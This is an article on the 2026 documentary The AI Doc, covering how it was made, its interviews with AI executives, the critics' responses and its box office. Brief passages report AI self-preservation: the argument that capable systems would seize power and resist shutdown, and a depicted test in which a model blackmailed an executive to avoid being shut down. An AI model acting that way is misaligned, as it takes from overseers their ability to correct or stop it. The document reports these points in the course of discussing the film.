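# The premiere, reviews and release of the documentary The AI Doc (2026)

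## The film, its makers and how it is built

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a 104-minute American documentary about artificial intelligence by two directors from Toronto, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in Utah on 27 January 2026, and Focus Features, a subsidiary of Universal Pictures, opened it in US cinemas on 27 March. Roher, who is about to become a father, appears on screen and asks AI researchers, critics and company heads what kind of world his son will live in. An apocaloptimist, in the film's sense, is someone who takes both the catastrophic and the hopeful predictions about AI seriously and acts to bring about the better outcome. Roher describes it in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* as refusing to choose between an AI that ends the world and one that saves it.

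Viewers have disagreed since the premiere about whether the film is alarmist, too soft on the industry, or both. Much of that disagreement comes from who started the project, who agreed to be interviewed and the order in which they speak.

### How the project began

The film began with two of its five producers, Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, rather than with its directors. Kwan and Wang had made the multiverse comedy *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which won seven Academy Awards in March 2023. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, Kwan recalls that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" contacted them the week after the ceremony to ask what they knew about AI. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT about four months earlier. Kwan does not name the callers, but they were very probably Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a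 non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. He mentions talks with the pair in the same interview, and Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* traces his alarm about AI to Harris's warnings. Harris, who helped to start the film, also became one of its main speakers.

Kwan did not think of himself as a documentary director, so he went to Roher, who had just won an Oscar of his own for *Navalny*, about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that Roher told the premiere-night audience he had sworn when he first refused. The producers told him the project was too important to turn down. He gave in, asked for a co-director and suggested Tyrell.

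Tyrell had never made a feature before *The AI Doc*. Killer Movie Reviews (2026) lists three earlier films: *I Thought I Told You to Shut Up!!* (2015), *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* (2018) and *Broken Orchestra* (2019). In the second, a short, he tries to work out who his father was from the objects his father left behind. According to Sundance Collab's *Charlie Tyrell*, it won the Canadian Screen Award for best short documentary and reached the Oscar shortlist. Tyrell joined the project in September 2023. Like Roher, he was expecting his first child, and their sons were born a week apart.

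Tyrell and Roher give different accounts of the key decision to tell the story through fatherhood. Tyrell said on a podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Facing the Future Without Looking Away* (2026), that Wang proposed it at a meeting in the producers' office. Roher told TheWrap that he blurted it out himself on a Zoom call. Tyrell refused to appear in the film because he had already made one autobiographical film and thought two directors with two babies would confuse people.

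Roher did the interviews, and Tyrell worked mostly off camera, shaping the material, overseeing the animation and telling Roher which parts of his own life would interest a stranger. In October 2023 Roher recorded a panicked conversation with his parents. Tyrell heard the tape early and felt sure it belonged in the film, but kept fairly quiet about it so that Roher could decide in his own time whether to share it. Otherwise, it is unclear how they divided the work. Tyrell says they had no set rules, and Roher talks of up to twelve people acting as directors, producers and editors at once. Almost everything on record about Tyrell's part comes from interviews that he and his colleagues gave to promote the film, so crediting a particular choice to one director is mostly guesswork.

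The makers meant to finish in about eight months, before the US election of November 2024, but the film took two and a half years. Focus Features acquired the worldwide rights in October 2024, when the film was still far from finished. Tyrell says the makers were not sure at that stage that it would play in cinemas.

The amount of material caused part of the delay. The team held about 140 preliminary interviews and filmed more than 40 people. This produced some 3,300 pages of transcripts according to Ferreira (2026), in *The AI Doc*, or 3,500 according to Tyrell. Ted Tremper, another producer, drew up what Kwan calls a map of who in the field believed what.

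The animation was also slow work. A puppet that stands for AI has a face of one-centimetre magnetic cubes on a metal box, and the animators took the cubes off and put them back in new positions between frames. They also rebuilt Roher's studio at full size in Toronto and piled notebooks, artwork and junk into a five-foot "anxiety mountain", with a model-railway figure of Roher on it. For a sequence about utopia, an animator made digital copies of Roher's drawings and of physical props and moved a virtual camera through them, so SLUG Magazine's *My Worries Remain After Watching The AI Doc* (2026) is not quite right to praise the effects as entirely practical. But the team deliberately kept AI out of its creative work, as No Film School's *The AI Doc Breakdown* notes. Tyrell told POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis* that he wanted fingerprints on the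 puppets and small mistakes, partly as a rebuke to the technology and partly because he thinks audiences warm to handmade things.

### Access to the company heads

Roher wanted to interview five chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Most of them said no at first. The team looked for anyone who knew one of the executives' chiefs of staff or babysitters, and Tremper kept asking. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis eventually sat for interviews, and Zuckerberg declined.

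Accounts differ on whether Musk declined to take part. Silverstein, writing for Sundance, says he and Zuckerberg both declined. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, says Musk agreed and never showed up. The filmmakers' account matches Tallerico's. Tyrell says Musk agreed through a third party, and the team got his number, texted him repeatedly and stood ready to film at a day's notice. Then the replies stopped, and they kept seeing him on the news with Donald Trump. Roher gives the same account, as do the producers Diane Becker and Tremper in The Business' *A human conversation with the producers of ‘The AI Doc’* (2026). "Declined" is probably a loose way of saying that he stopped replying.

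Kwan told Den of Geek that people like the three who took part have no reason to speak on camera without control over the message, so the producers designed a film even-handed enough to include both the most frightened and the most excited. Some participants, whom he does not name, were still unhappy about sharing it with their opponents. Kwan also favours this design because he thinks the companies get on with their plans while a polarised public argues. Both reasons may be sincere, but the first matters more for judging how gently Roher treats his guests, because they would probably not have agreed to appear in a film that set out to build a case against them.

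Asked about raising a child in a world with AI, Altman answers, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." His son was born in February 2025, so Roher must have filmed the interview before then, and is unlikely to have done so before the summer of 2024, when Altman could first have expected a March birth. The footage was at least eleven months old at Sundance and possibly a year and a half. Roher's own son was two by the time Roher spoke to Toronto Life about the finished film, so he had very likely been a father for some months when he interviewed Altman.

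Tyrell remembers the AI images of September 2023 as dreamlike or nightmarish, with six-fingered people, and says such errors had become rare by the film's release. Harris warns on camera that any example will look clumsy by the time anyone sees it. The makers knew this and tried to build the film around the economic, political and ideological pressures on the companies, which change more slowly than the products. The executives' comments about being trapped in a race have not dated, but Altman's remark that OpenAI can use its lead to make AI safe depends on OpenAI having a lead. Some of the film's material is more recent than his interview. It depicts a test in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic first reported a similar test in May 2025.

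### The film in order

The first part of the film is a primer on AI. According to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg explain that AI models learn from more data than anyone could read in several lifetimes, and several speakers admit that they cannot fully explain how these models work.

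The film then turns to people who fear existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes their arguments in his *Movie Review*. Jeffrey Ladish begins with the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and impossible to reach once you are dead. A capable system would therefore have reason to gather power and resist shutdown, even without malice, whatever its makers had asked it to do. Connor Leahy compares people to ants, which nobody hates but which die if they are in the way of a new highway. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people would have poor chances on a planet shared with much smarter beings that want other things and do not care about them. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people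 can, might become superhuman this decade. The discussion is non-technical, and Mowshowitz cannot recall hearing the word "alignment", the field's term for getting AI systems to want what their makers intend.

Roher also asks his guests whether they would have a child now. Harris says he knows people working on AI risk who do not expect their children to reach high school. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk*, reports that Yudkowsky advises against bringing any more children into the world, but Mowshowitz understood him to be speaking only for himself.

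Roher, by now badly frightened, asks whether there is a way to be an optimist. The next group of speakers is optimistic, including accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible because they expect the benefits to outweigh the dangers. Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, points to how much technology has improved human life and promises today's newborns "a period of glorious transformation". Guillaume Verdon, better known by his online name Beff Jezos, says that people have always feared new tools and that the fear can be useful. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, also appears in this group and talks almost entirely about benefits. One speaker asks whether humanity can survive without AGI, citing the danger of an asteroid strike. Harris and others from the earlier part then return to say that they believe in the benefits too,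 but that the benefits do not remove the danger.

The mood drops again when the film turns to critics of AI's present harms, researchers and journalists who hold that talk of future superintelligence distracts from the damage AI does now. The journalist Karen Hao and the linguist Emily Bender point to data centres that use large amounts of electricity and water, some of them in drought-prone parts of the United States. Bender adds that the usual way of talking about AI can "exclude and dehumanize the people it is already impacting". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru speaks for the same camp. This section moves quickly and also covers deepfakes, inequality and lost jobs. Mowshowitz, who has little sympathy with the camp, says the film doesn't examine any of its specific claims in depth, and the camp's supporters might well agree with him on that.

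Roher then turns to the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to build more capable AI sooner than they would alone. Leahy calls several projects racing for AGI at once the worst possible situation. Harris describes a narrow path between giving everyone unlimited access to the technology, which he expects to end in disastrous misuse, and shutting it down, which would lose its benefits. Hassabis objects that a shutdown would need everyone, including China, to take part.

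The company heads appear late in the film, after the audience has heard why it might distrust them. Altman is soft-spoken and sombre. His approach to safety is to release systems step by step and test them as he goes. When Roher asks him to promise that all will be well, he replies, "That is impossible." Amodei says the train will not stop and will squash anyone who steps in front of it, and he wants governments to help with coordination. Hassabis wants that coordination to be international. Roher is friendly and does not press them hard. Tyrell, who watched over a video link, noticed their media training and small manoeuvres to control the conversation. Roher has since been blunter, telling Toronto Life that he found Altman's views on how companies roll out the technology "insufficient".

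Family scenes run through the film. About two thirds of the way in, it plays Roher's recorded call to his parents, who remind him that some apocalypse has always been looming. Later his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, says in voice-over that the world is always ending and always beginning too. The film then seems to end on a montage of babies and the thought that people have come through great changes before. Roher decides he cannot leave it there, though Mowshowitz wonders whether he ever really meant to.

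The film then calls for action, and accounts differ on how much it asks. Mowshowitz heard a plea to call your congressman and seek an international treaty, with a link for those who want to join in. TechRepublic lists international coordination, corporate transparency, legal liability and regulation that adapts as the technology changes, with the control of nuclear weapons as the precedent. In *Movie Review*, Aaronson, a computer scientist who knows about half the cast, summarizes it as a demand that elected leaders steer AGI, because even well-meaning company heads cannot leave the race on their own. Ferreira thought it asked for little more than holding the people at the top to account.

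## The Sundance premiere and the first reviews, January and February 2026

Roher and Tyrell first showed the film to the public on 27 January 2026 at the Ray Theatre in Park City, in Sundance's Premieres section. Roher introduced it as the most personal and hardest thing he had ever made, and said he had made it for his family. Altman's line about expecting a child in March drew what Silverstein calls a "half-laugh, half-gasp" from the audience. Roher told the audience afterwards that he still had doubts after he took the job, and that for a while he thought he had made "a grave mistake". He also said that although the film was about AI, it was really about his family, which at least one critic would hold against it.

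Silverstein was writing for the festival's own website, so his praise counts for little as a verdict on the film, but his description of the evening is more useful. He writes that the film never pretends neutrality is its goal, which is hard to reconcile with the account of Kwan, one of the producers, who says the makers designed it to be even-handed. Most of the January critics, whether or not they liked the film, thought it was trying hard to be balanced.

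Kwan says festival audiences began talking to strangers about the film as soon as the credits rolled. The team also showed it to high-school students in Salt Lake City, where a heavy ChatGPT user said the film had made him question how he used the chatbot. Kwan told these stories in an interview for Focus Features, which had a financial interest in promoting the film, but one of the more careful reviewers also admired the film's ability to start conversations.

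### The first reviews

Brian Tallerico, the managing editor of RogerEbert.com, wrote his *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* from the premiere. He most liked that the film tried to raise awareness more than to reach conclusions. If there was even a chance that the frightened researchers were right, he wanted to know why people weren't talking about it more. He also liked Roher's curiosity and thought Roher was wise to leave the big statements to the experts.

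Tallerico's main complaint was about money. The optimists in the film imagine a digital tutor for every student and an AI doctor in every home, and he wanted Roher to ask who would get them. Some speakers compare AI to fire, and he replied that the richest one per cent never controlled fire. He also wanted more time on harms that have already happened, such as software that undresses people in photographs and chatbots that tell users how to kill themselves.

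Tyrell shares the worry about money. After the release, the host of Info-Tech's podcast *The Most Insidious AI Narrative* asked him which dangers still troubled him, and he began with the growing wealth gap. He said companies present AI as a tool to help individuals, but its use by billions of people makes those who are already powerful more powerful. Tremper agreed. The filmmakers cared about inequality, but Tallerico found too little about it in the film.

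Most of the shorter notices were favourable. Derrick Murray, at Nerdbot, called the film timely, urgent and funny. Reality TV World liked its human approach and thought the very fast editing made the ideas easier to digest. Its reviewer described Roher moving from curiosity to acceptance, with two periods of fear in between, and counted five direct forms of action that the experts recommend at the end. Ferreira, in February, found the film a brisk and optimistic primer that makes the debate understandable but cannot cover everything. IndieWire gave it a B+, according to the aggregator Particle News (2026). SLUG Magazine praised the balance and the handmade look but called the film "a bit of a waterboard of information", and wondered whether that was the point. John C. Lyden also reviewed it for the academic *Journal of Religion & Film*.

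The harshest of the January reviews from the film press was TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026). Its critic's main objection was false balance, in that the film gives equal credence to both sides even though the heads of the AI companies have an enormous financial interest in one of them. The critic also thought that letting speakers talk at length unchallenged made their order matter too much. The film begins in desperation, moves to hope and ends, in the critic's view, with the generic lesson that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best.

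TheWrap's critic questioned the promise of a "post-scarcity" society, in which nobody has to work, because people who have lost their jobs to AI will still get bills, and the health insurers that AI is supposed to replace will still want to make money. The film reaches this problem late and does not go far into it. The critic also found Roher's story distracting, because the constant cuts to his face and the emotional voice-over make a subject that affects everyone seem to be about his anxieties.

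The critic overstates some of this. According to the review, the company heads say that people should certainly have children because everything will be great, but Altman refuses to promise that. Harris and others also return to answer the optimists. Roher himself seldom challenges them, though, and a viewer who knows nothing about the companies' finances would have to work out alone why Altman's confidence deserves less trust than a disinterested researcher's. The complaint that the film is out of date is weaker. The critic faults it for missing the sexualised images of real people that Musk's chatbot Grok had recently produced, and a United Nations statement on water that was one week old.

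Screen Daily (2026) called the film "toothless". Its critic found the early warnings compelling but heard little more than a sales pitch from optimists such as Verdon, who assume that people will use AI for the common good despite the deepfakes they have already made with it. The critic was disappointed by Roher's evident relief on hearing these speakers and did not find it very convincing. In *Navalny*, the critic noted, Roher sometimes asked Alexei Navalny tough questions and got candid answers, but there was very little of that in this film. The critic thought the film improved once the company heads appeared, and judged Altman far sharper and more nuanced than the film's other advocates for AI.

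The comparison with *Navalny* is a fair description of what is on screen. But the company heads did not have Navalny's strong reasons to talk to a sympathetic film-maker. That explains the gentler manner, though it doesn't make the answers more informative.

### The missing artists

TheWrap and Screen Daily both noted that the film has almost nothing about what AI may do to artists, even though artists made it and the audience was full of film-makers. TheWrap's critic meant both lost jobs and models trained on other people's work without permission.

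The makers talk readily elsewhere about AI's effect on film-making. Roher told POV Magazine he expects that fewer films will be made, with fewer writers, directors and cinematographers, and that many people will not achieve their ambitions. Tyrell told the same magazine that he had been wondering how film-making would change. Wang describes asking an AI system for a fifteen-second fight scene and getting one with the actor Donnie Yen, whose likeness it had "clearly stolen". Daysha Broadway, one of the film's two editors, took the job partly because she thought AI might affect her own work. According to Particle News, the film ends with a warning not to train AI on it.

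It is odd that the film barely mentions a worry that so many people on the production shared. Perhaps they thought a general audience would care less about film workers than about its own children, or they feared looking self-interested, but none of them seems to have explained why.

### Emily Bender's objection

The most hostile response came from Emily Bender, a linguist who speaks in the film's section on present harms. She saw it at Sundance and wrote about it with Decca Muldowney on 31 January, in the newsletter of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Bender had agreed to an interview because she thought Roher was trying to make sense of how people talk about AI so that he could better inform his audience, but in her view he did not do that. A Sundance programmer introduced the screening by praising the film's "informational integrity", and Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale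 of two "AI" documentaries*, reply that it would be hard to find a less accurate description.

Muldowney and Bender call the film a vehicle for hype "of the doomer-booster variety". "Doomer" is an often insulting word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and a "booster" is an enthusiast. They think the two groups, which most people see as opponents, make the same mistake, because both believe that enough computing power and training data will produce the immensely powerful systems they imagine. In the critics' view, hearing from doomers first and boosters afterwards therefore gives the audience the same exaggeration twice instead of correcting it.

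Muldowney and Bender's complaint about facts is easier to check. One speaker says that AI can generate images and video "from scratch", and Roher doesn't challenge him or her. Muldowney and Bender reply that these systems can make pictures only because companies built them from vast collections of existing ones, most of them stolen. Another speaker reasons that because a language model learns to put a full stop at the end of a sentence, AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe, and nobody objects. They also say the film groups very different products together as "AI" and confuses them with technology that does not exist.

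Two loose statements in 104 minutes is not many, and "from scratch" is partly true, because a model does produce pictures that did not exist before. But a newcomer could easily take the phrase to mean that the system needed nobody else's work, and the film covers artists too briefly to correct that impression. Whether the feared and hoped-for systems are imaginary is a much larger question, and fact-checking in an interview could not have settled it. Roher knew from interviewing Bender that his guests disagreed about it, and he could have told viewers so.

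Muldowney and Bender also question the journey Roher appears to make. They noticed that many clips in the part where he looks for a middle way between the frightened and the hopeful come from interviews shown earlier, so he cannot have met these people in the order the film suggests. Davis Coombe, who edited the film with Broadway, more or less confirmed this when he told the interview series *Art of the Cut* that the team went back to its main interviewees several times. He called Roher's story a narrative device for getting through what was otherwise an academic essay. Documentaries often rearrange time like this, but it matters more here because the film relies on viewers trusting Roher's changes of mind.

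Finally, Muldowney and Bender cite a Variety report that the press teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed, and take this as a sign that the film has little credibility. They do not say whether the press teams were impressed by the finished film or by the approach that persuaded their bosses to be interviewed. A press team could also be pleased with a film that treated its company fairly, so this is the weakest part of their case.

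### The comparison with *Ghost in the Machine*

Bender could compare Roher's film with Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which had opened the day before at the Yarrow Theatre in the festival's NEXT section. She appears in both films and had joined the onstage discussion after Veatch's. She plainly felt that Veatch had made better use of her.

Veatch started from an experience much like one Roher describes. In *The AI Doc*, Roher tells Altman that his project began when he tried an image generator, "probably yours", and was both impressed and terrified. Altman says that this is the usual reaction. Veatch had joined a group of artists testing OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Its racist and sexist output horrified her, as did the company's lack of interest when she raised the problem. She began reading, followed the footnotes and interviewed about three dozen people over Zoom for a film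 she paid for herself, according to Documentary Magazine.

According to *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* (Adams, 2026), another account from the festival's site, Veatch's film is a history that traces the statistics behind machine learning to Karl Pearson and other mathematicians. They developed their methods for eugenics, the programme of improving the human population by controlling who has children. The film shows William Shockley, the physicist who brought the silicon industry to California, proposing on television to pay people to undergo sterilisation. It also shows the computer scientist John McCarthy explaining that he and his colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" to describe their work to possible funders. Veatch concludes that the term is still mainly a sales pitch. She then turns to the environmental damage and the badly treated workers behind today's systems.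 A label in the corner of the screen marks what is AI-generated and what is not.

Veatch left out the company heads on purpose. She told Filmmaker Magazine, in a remark Bui quotes in *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, that their views already fill the newspapers and that she would not trust a story that featured their voices. Muldowney and Bender prefer this approach because it puts the industry's claims in a context the industry did not choose. It also avoids the conflicts of interest that TheWrap complained about, since nobody with a company to promote speaks in the film.

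But it leaves Veatch with hardly anyone to disagree with her. In POV Magazine's *Ghost in the Machine Review* (2026), Jason Gorber admired the film's ambition but complained that it repeats some of its shakier claims several times "without even the semblance of counterargument", and that it sometimes argues to people who already agree. He also doubted that ugly origins doom a technology. That seems right, because Pearson's views on race are a good reason to look hard at how people use his methods but do not show what a language model can do. Gorber wanted more about the workers in English-speaking African countries who help to train AI systems. Veatch had an advantage over Roher on this subject but, in his view, covered it only superficially.

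Critics disagreed about whether *The AI Doc* or *Ghost in the Machine* was gloomier. Book and Film Globe's *At Sundance, Filmmaking and the Festival Contemplate Apocalypse and Rebirth Collide* called *The AI Doc* the sunnier film. *AI or Not-AI, 2026 Sundance Film Festival films discuss AI’s history* (2026), from the Park City local news site TownLift, found more cause for optimism in *Ghost in the Machine* because it explores how people might use the technology on problems worth solving. Bui, who is sceptical of AI, did not expect either film to change other sceptics' minds much. She found Roher's hopefulness naive at first but thought the film traced his change of mind deftly.

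The two teams do not seem to have been hostile to each other. Veatch joined Roher, Tyrell and Kwan for Sundance Collab's panel *Beyond the Hype*, and Roher told Bui that the more films on the subject, the better.

### How the filmmakers explain their method

Roher, Tyrell and Kwan do not appear to have replied directly to Bender or to the reviewers who found the questioning soft. Their comments on their method come from interviews promoting the film, and some address the criticism.

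Roher told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by SHOOTonline's *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026), that he plays a "pea-brain regular person" trying to find out what is going on. Tremper said the film requires no prior knowledge, and that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it. Wang calls Roher a "BS meter" because he stops people and asks what exactly they mean. That is a useful habit in a primer, and Screen Daily's critic thought the film would suit people who had not been following the subject. But it clarifies claims without testing them, and Bender complains that nobody then asked whether the claims were true.

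The editing also affects how credulous Roher looks. Broadway kept a collection of shots of Roher's face and cut to them because he stands for the audience. Coombe says many of the reactions are "faked", meaning they come from other moments in the interview, though he thinks the best ones are genuine. A nod after an optimist's promise is therefore poor evidence that Roher believed it. This may be part of why Screen Daily's critic found his relief unconvincing, but the makers are still responsible because they chose to show him relieved.

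The company heads appear late in the film, at first by accident. They took so long to agree to take part that the editors already had most of a film without them. Coombe says the team then saw that viewers would be waiting for answers by that point, and that spreading the executives through the earlier sections would have left nothing to build towards. Roher goes into these interviews expecting to learn the truth.

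The makers' best defence may be what Roher learned from the executives. Shortly after the cinema release, he said in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* that they "don't have clarity" and cannot make anyone feel better, because they do not know what will happen either. If that is the film's real discovery, Roher did not need a hostile interview. He only had to ask for reassurance and let the audience see that he got none, as when Altman refuses to promise a good outcome.

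Hyperallergic's *How to Survive AI* (2026), which compared the film with another documentary after the release, complained that Roher does not press Altman or Amodei on environmental damage, labour or deepfakes, and that he congratulates Altman on his coming baby. Roher was much more critical when he spoke to Toronto Life. He said that Amodei talks about the AI industry as if it were a high school full of children he likes and dislikes, and that Altman was the scariest of the three executives and "a genius communicator". Kwan told Den of Geek that the public should not trust the big technology companies as they stand. Tyrell says he believes in the technology but not in the companies.

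A viewer who had already heard all this might be suspicious of Altman's calm answers. Screen Daily's critic, judging only from the film, thought Altman was its best advocate for AI.

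## The release in cinemas and on streaming services, March to October 2026

In March the film played at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, and then at several university previews. Wang was due to take questions at one in Boston on 16 March, according to Emerson College's *Invitation*. The University of Southern California offered free seats to the public on 24 March, and NYU Tisch's *Screening* announced a discussion with the internet writer Clay Shirky after a showing on 25 March. Focus Features opened the film across the United States on Friday 27 March.

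### The campaign to fill the cinemas

Some of the film's keenest promoters did not work for the studio or the film-makers. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. On 19 March its staff asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend and to press friends and relatives to do the same.

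In *“The AI Doc” is coming out March 26*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Bensinger and Beckeck (2026) argued that a good first weekend would lead more cinemas to book the film and keep it for longer, and would make foreign distributors more likely to take it. They thought that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, might never have become a New York Times bestseller if supporters had not bought copies. They considered the film comparable to the book as a way to warn politicians and the public. They also suggested hiring whole cinemas, and said that MIRI might help to pay.

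They disclosed that two MIRI employees had given interviews for the film, and said MIRI had no part in making it. MIRI (2026) repeated the appeal and the disclosure in its newsletter, which names Yudkowsky as one of the film's speakers. The same issue advertised a march in San Francisco to demand that AI companies commit to a conditional pause.

The disclosure addresses the suspicion that MIRI was promoting its own film. MIRI still had an interest in how the film did, because it takes one of MIRI's main arguments to people who would never read the book. MIRI's enthusiasm is also some evidence about the film's effect, because Yudkowsky's colleagues expected audiences to leave more worried even though he appears alongside people who think he is badly wrong.

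### What the film earned

Even with this help, the film did modestly. According to The Numbers, a site that tracks film revenue, it took $646,020 from 786 cinemas in its first weekend, or $822 per cinema, and came twelfth in the US chart. If tickets cost $12 to $16, about 40,000 to 54,000 people saw it over those three days, or roughly 50 to 70 per cinema.

Takings fell by 61 per cent the next weekend, although the film was still in the same 786 cinemas. The number of cinemas never rose, so the chain of events that MIRI hoped for did not start. The film earned more than twice as much on Saturday 4 April as on the day before. This might reflect group bookings of the kind MIRI encouraged, but it was also the Easter weekend.

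The count stops on 9 April at $1,271,825, and The Numbers had not changed it by June. The $1.3 million often given for the film is this figure rounded up. The count is very nearly final but probably a little low, since Laemmle's *AI Doc* shows that one cinema in the Los Angeles area kept the film until 19 April. At the same ticket prices, roughly 80,000 to 106,000 people saw it in American cinemas. The film also had limited releases in New Zealand and Uruguay in March and in Australia in May, but The Numbers lists no earnings from them.

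*October 8*, a documentary about antisemitism in America after the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023, opened in March 2025 in only 127 cinemas. It made $234,481 in its first weekend, or about $1,850 per cinema, according to its page on The Numbers. Its US total of $1,368,458 was slightly more than that of *The AI Doc*, which played in six times as many cinemas. *October 8* played for almost four weeks on average, compared with two for *The AI Doc*. *Melania*, a documentary about the president's wife, made about $7 million in its first weekend in early 2026. Fortune (2026) called that the best opening for a documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films, though poor for a film that cost so much.

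Focus Features may have booked too many cinemas. It also made the film available to rent or buy online from 14 April, eighteen days after it opened, which gave people a good reason to stay at home. MIRI soon had a banner on its website advertising that date instead. The small cinema audience is therefore weak evidence of how many people were curious about AI.

### The reviews from March onward

Critics writing around the release disagreed much as those at Sundance had, but the executives' interviews now seemed more dated. The harshest general review appeared in The Verge in early March. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, argued that the filmmakers had won excellent access and hardly used it. In his view, the frightened speakers and the optimists both describe the most extreme outcomes at length with little pushback, so the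 first half plays like "an overlong advertisement for the technology". He added that AI companies use talk of catastrophe to convince people that their products matter.

This is close to Emily Bender's complaint in January that doomers and boosters exaggerate in the same way. The point about advertising applies to some of the company heads, though a warning can be good publicity and still be true. It applies less to the people who deliver most of the film's warnings, because Yudkowsky has no AI product to sell and his employer wants the companies to stop.

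Pulliam-Moore thought the film was much stronger once it reached Karen Hao and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher turned whistleblower. They describe AI products as reflections of the companies that build them, and this part of the film explains that language models find patterns in huge amounts of data. He objected that the film covers the badly paid workers who prepare that data too quickly.

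Pulliam-Moore also considered the interviews with Altman and Amodei in light of that month's news. Altman was under attack for a deal to supply the US Department of Defense with models that, as Pulliam-Moore put it, could be used for domestic mass surveillance. Amodei had spent weeks resisting the Pentagon's demand for unchecked access to Anthropic's technology. Given these disputes, Pulliam-Moore found Roher's questions about how the two men felt about the future shallow. He accepted that Roher could not have foreseen either dispute. But Roher could have asked both men what they would refuse to sell to an army, and their answers would have been useful in March.

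Hyperallergic also found the interviews soft but was kinder about the rest of the film. Its critic admired the collages that accompany Roher's conversations with his wife, because something so plainly handmade answers the inhumanity of AI tools better than an argument could. But the critic thought the film often simplified itself until no coherent criticism was possible, and called the word "apocaloptimist" a false equivalence that weakens the ending. That last criticism seems a little unfair. Roher told Engadget that people can still shape the future by criticising AI or rejecting it outright, and he does not use the word to mean that good and bad outcomes are equally likely, though a viewer who has just heard both sides at similar length could easily take it that way.

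Chuck Bowen of Style Weekly, in Richmond, Virginia, made a more political objection in a review quoted on Rotten Tomatoes. He wrote that there might be a case for trusting people who grow more powerful every day while others find it harder to earn a living, but that Roher and Tyrell do not make it.

Several critics complained more mildly that the film offers little to people who already follow the subject. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* recommended Hao's book on OpenAI to them instead. Its critic thought Roher was addressing people who occasionally use ChatGPT without knowing why it is controversial, and that the film usefully exposes for them the technology industry's almost religious devotion to AI. Stuart Shave of Big Picture Big Sound expected casual followers of the news to find it as gripping as a panic attack and everyone else to nod along.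 He called the film "a highly animated, anxious shrug". FilmSpeak found its outlook pragmatic but wanted more depth.

Vox's *No, AI is not the end of the world* (2026) went further and argued that the film had come too late. It opens with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke predicting in 1964 that computers would one day outthink their makers. The critic thought this fear of replacement explained why the pregnancy works so well on screen, since parents also make the people who will replace them. She saw that Roher wanted to reach viewers of her grandmother's generation, who confuse AI with smartphones and spellcheck. A primer in 2026 was probably not too late for them, but they may also be the people least likely to go out and see one.

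The favourable reviews tended to value the film for the audience it might reach. In *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI*, Garrett warned that its twee, folksy style would make some viewers grind their teeth. He compared the animation to spoonfuls of sugar that help the medicine go down, and thought that the film, despite its flaws, might have found a way to interest everyone in a subject that needs their attention. Screen Anarchy's review called it a "must-see" and stressed how personal the subject is for Roher, a personal element that TheWrap's critic had found distracting in January.

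Nonfics liked the film, though its critic agreed that AI moves too fast for a documentary to keep up. The critic saw it as a film about how to live with any frightening issue, with AI only as the example. Altman's old interview hardly affects that purpose, but it is a real drawback for anyone who went to learn about AI.

### The scores

The aggregate scores look better than many of these reviews. In early June Rotten Tomatoes rated 89 per cent of 53 reviews favourable, and by 21 October the share was 86 per cent of 57. That is 47 favourable reviews in June and 49 in October, so two of the four added reviews were unfavourable, unless a critic changed or withdrew a review. The site's summary of the reviews calls the film "a balanced inquiry", though the film's harshest reviewers thought its balance was false. Metacritic, which uses a weighted average of critics' ratings, gave the film 65 out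 of 100 in April, based on ten reviews.

The two sites measure different things. If nine out of ten critics think a film is decent and give it 65 out of 100, and the tenth dislikes it and gives it 35, then 90 per cent of the reviews are favourable but the average score is only 62. A high percentage on Rotten Tomatoes means that few critics disliked a film, but it doesn't measure how much the others liked it.

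On her own website, Sarah G. Vincent wrote that the film lost her before the forty-minute mark. She still gave the directors a positive score "by the skin of their teeth", because she was judging whether they had achieved their aims and could satisfy their audience. Douglas Davidson of Elements of Madness gave it three and a half stars out of five. Ty Burr gave it two and a half out of four, calling it useful as far as it goes but saying it did not go nearly far enough.

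But that explains only part of the gap. The average rating on Rotten Tomatoes in October was 7.4 out of 10, well above Metacritic's 65 out of 100, so the ten critics on Metacritic also seem to have liked the film less than the larger group did.

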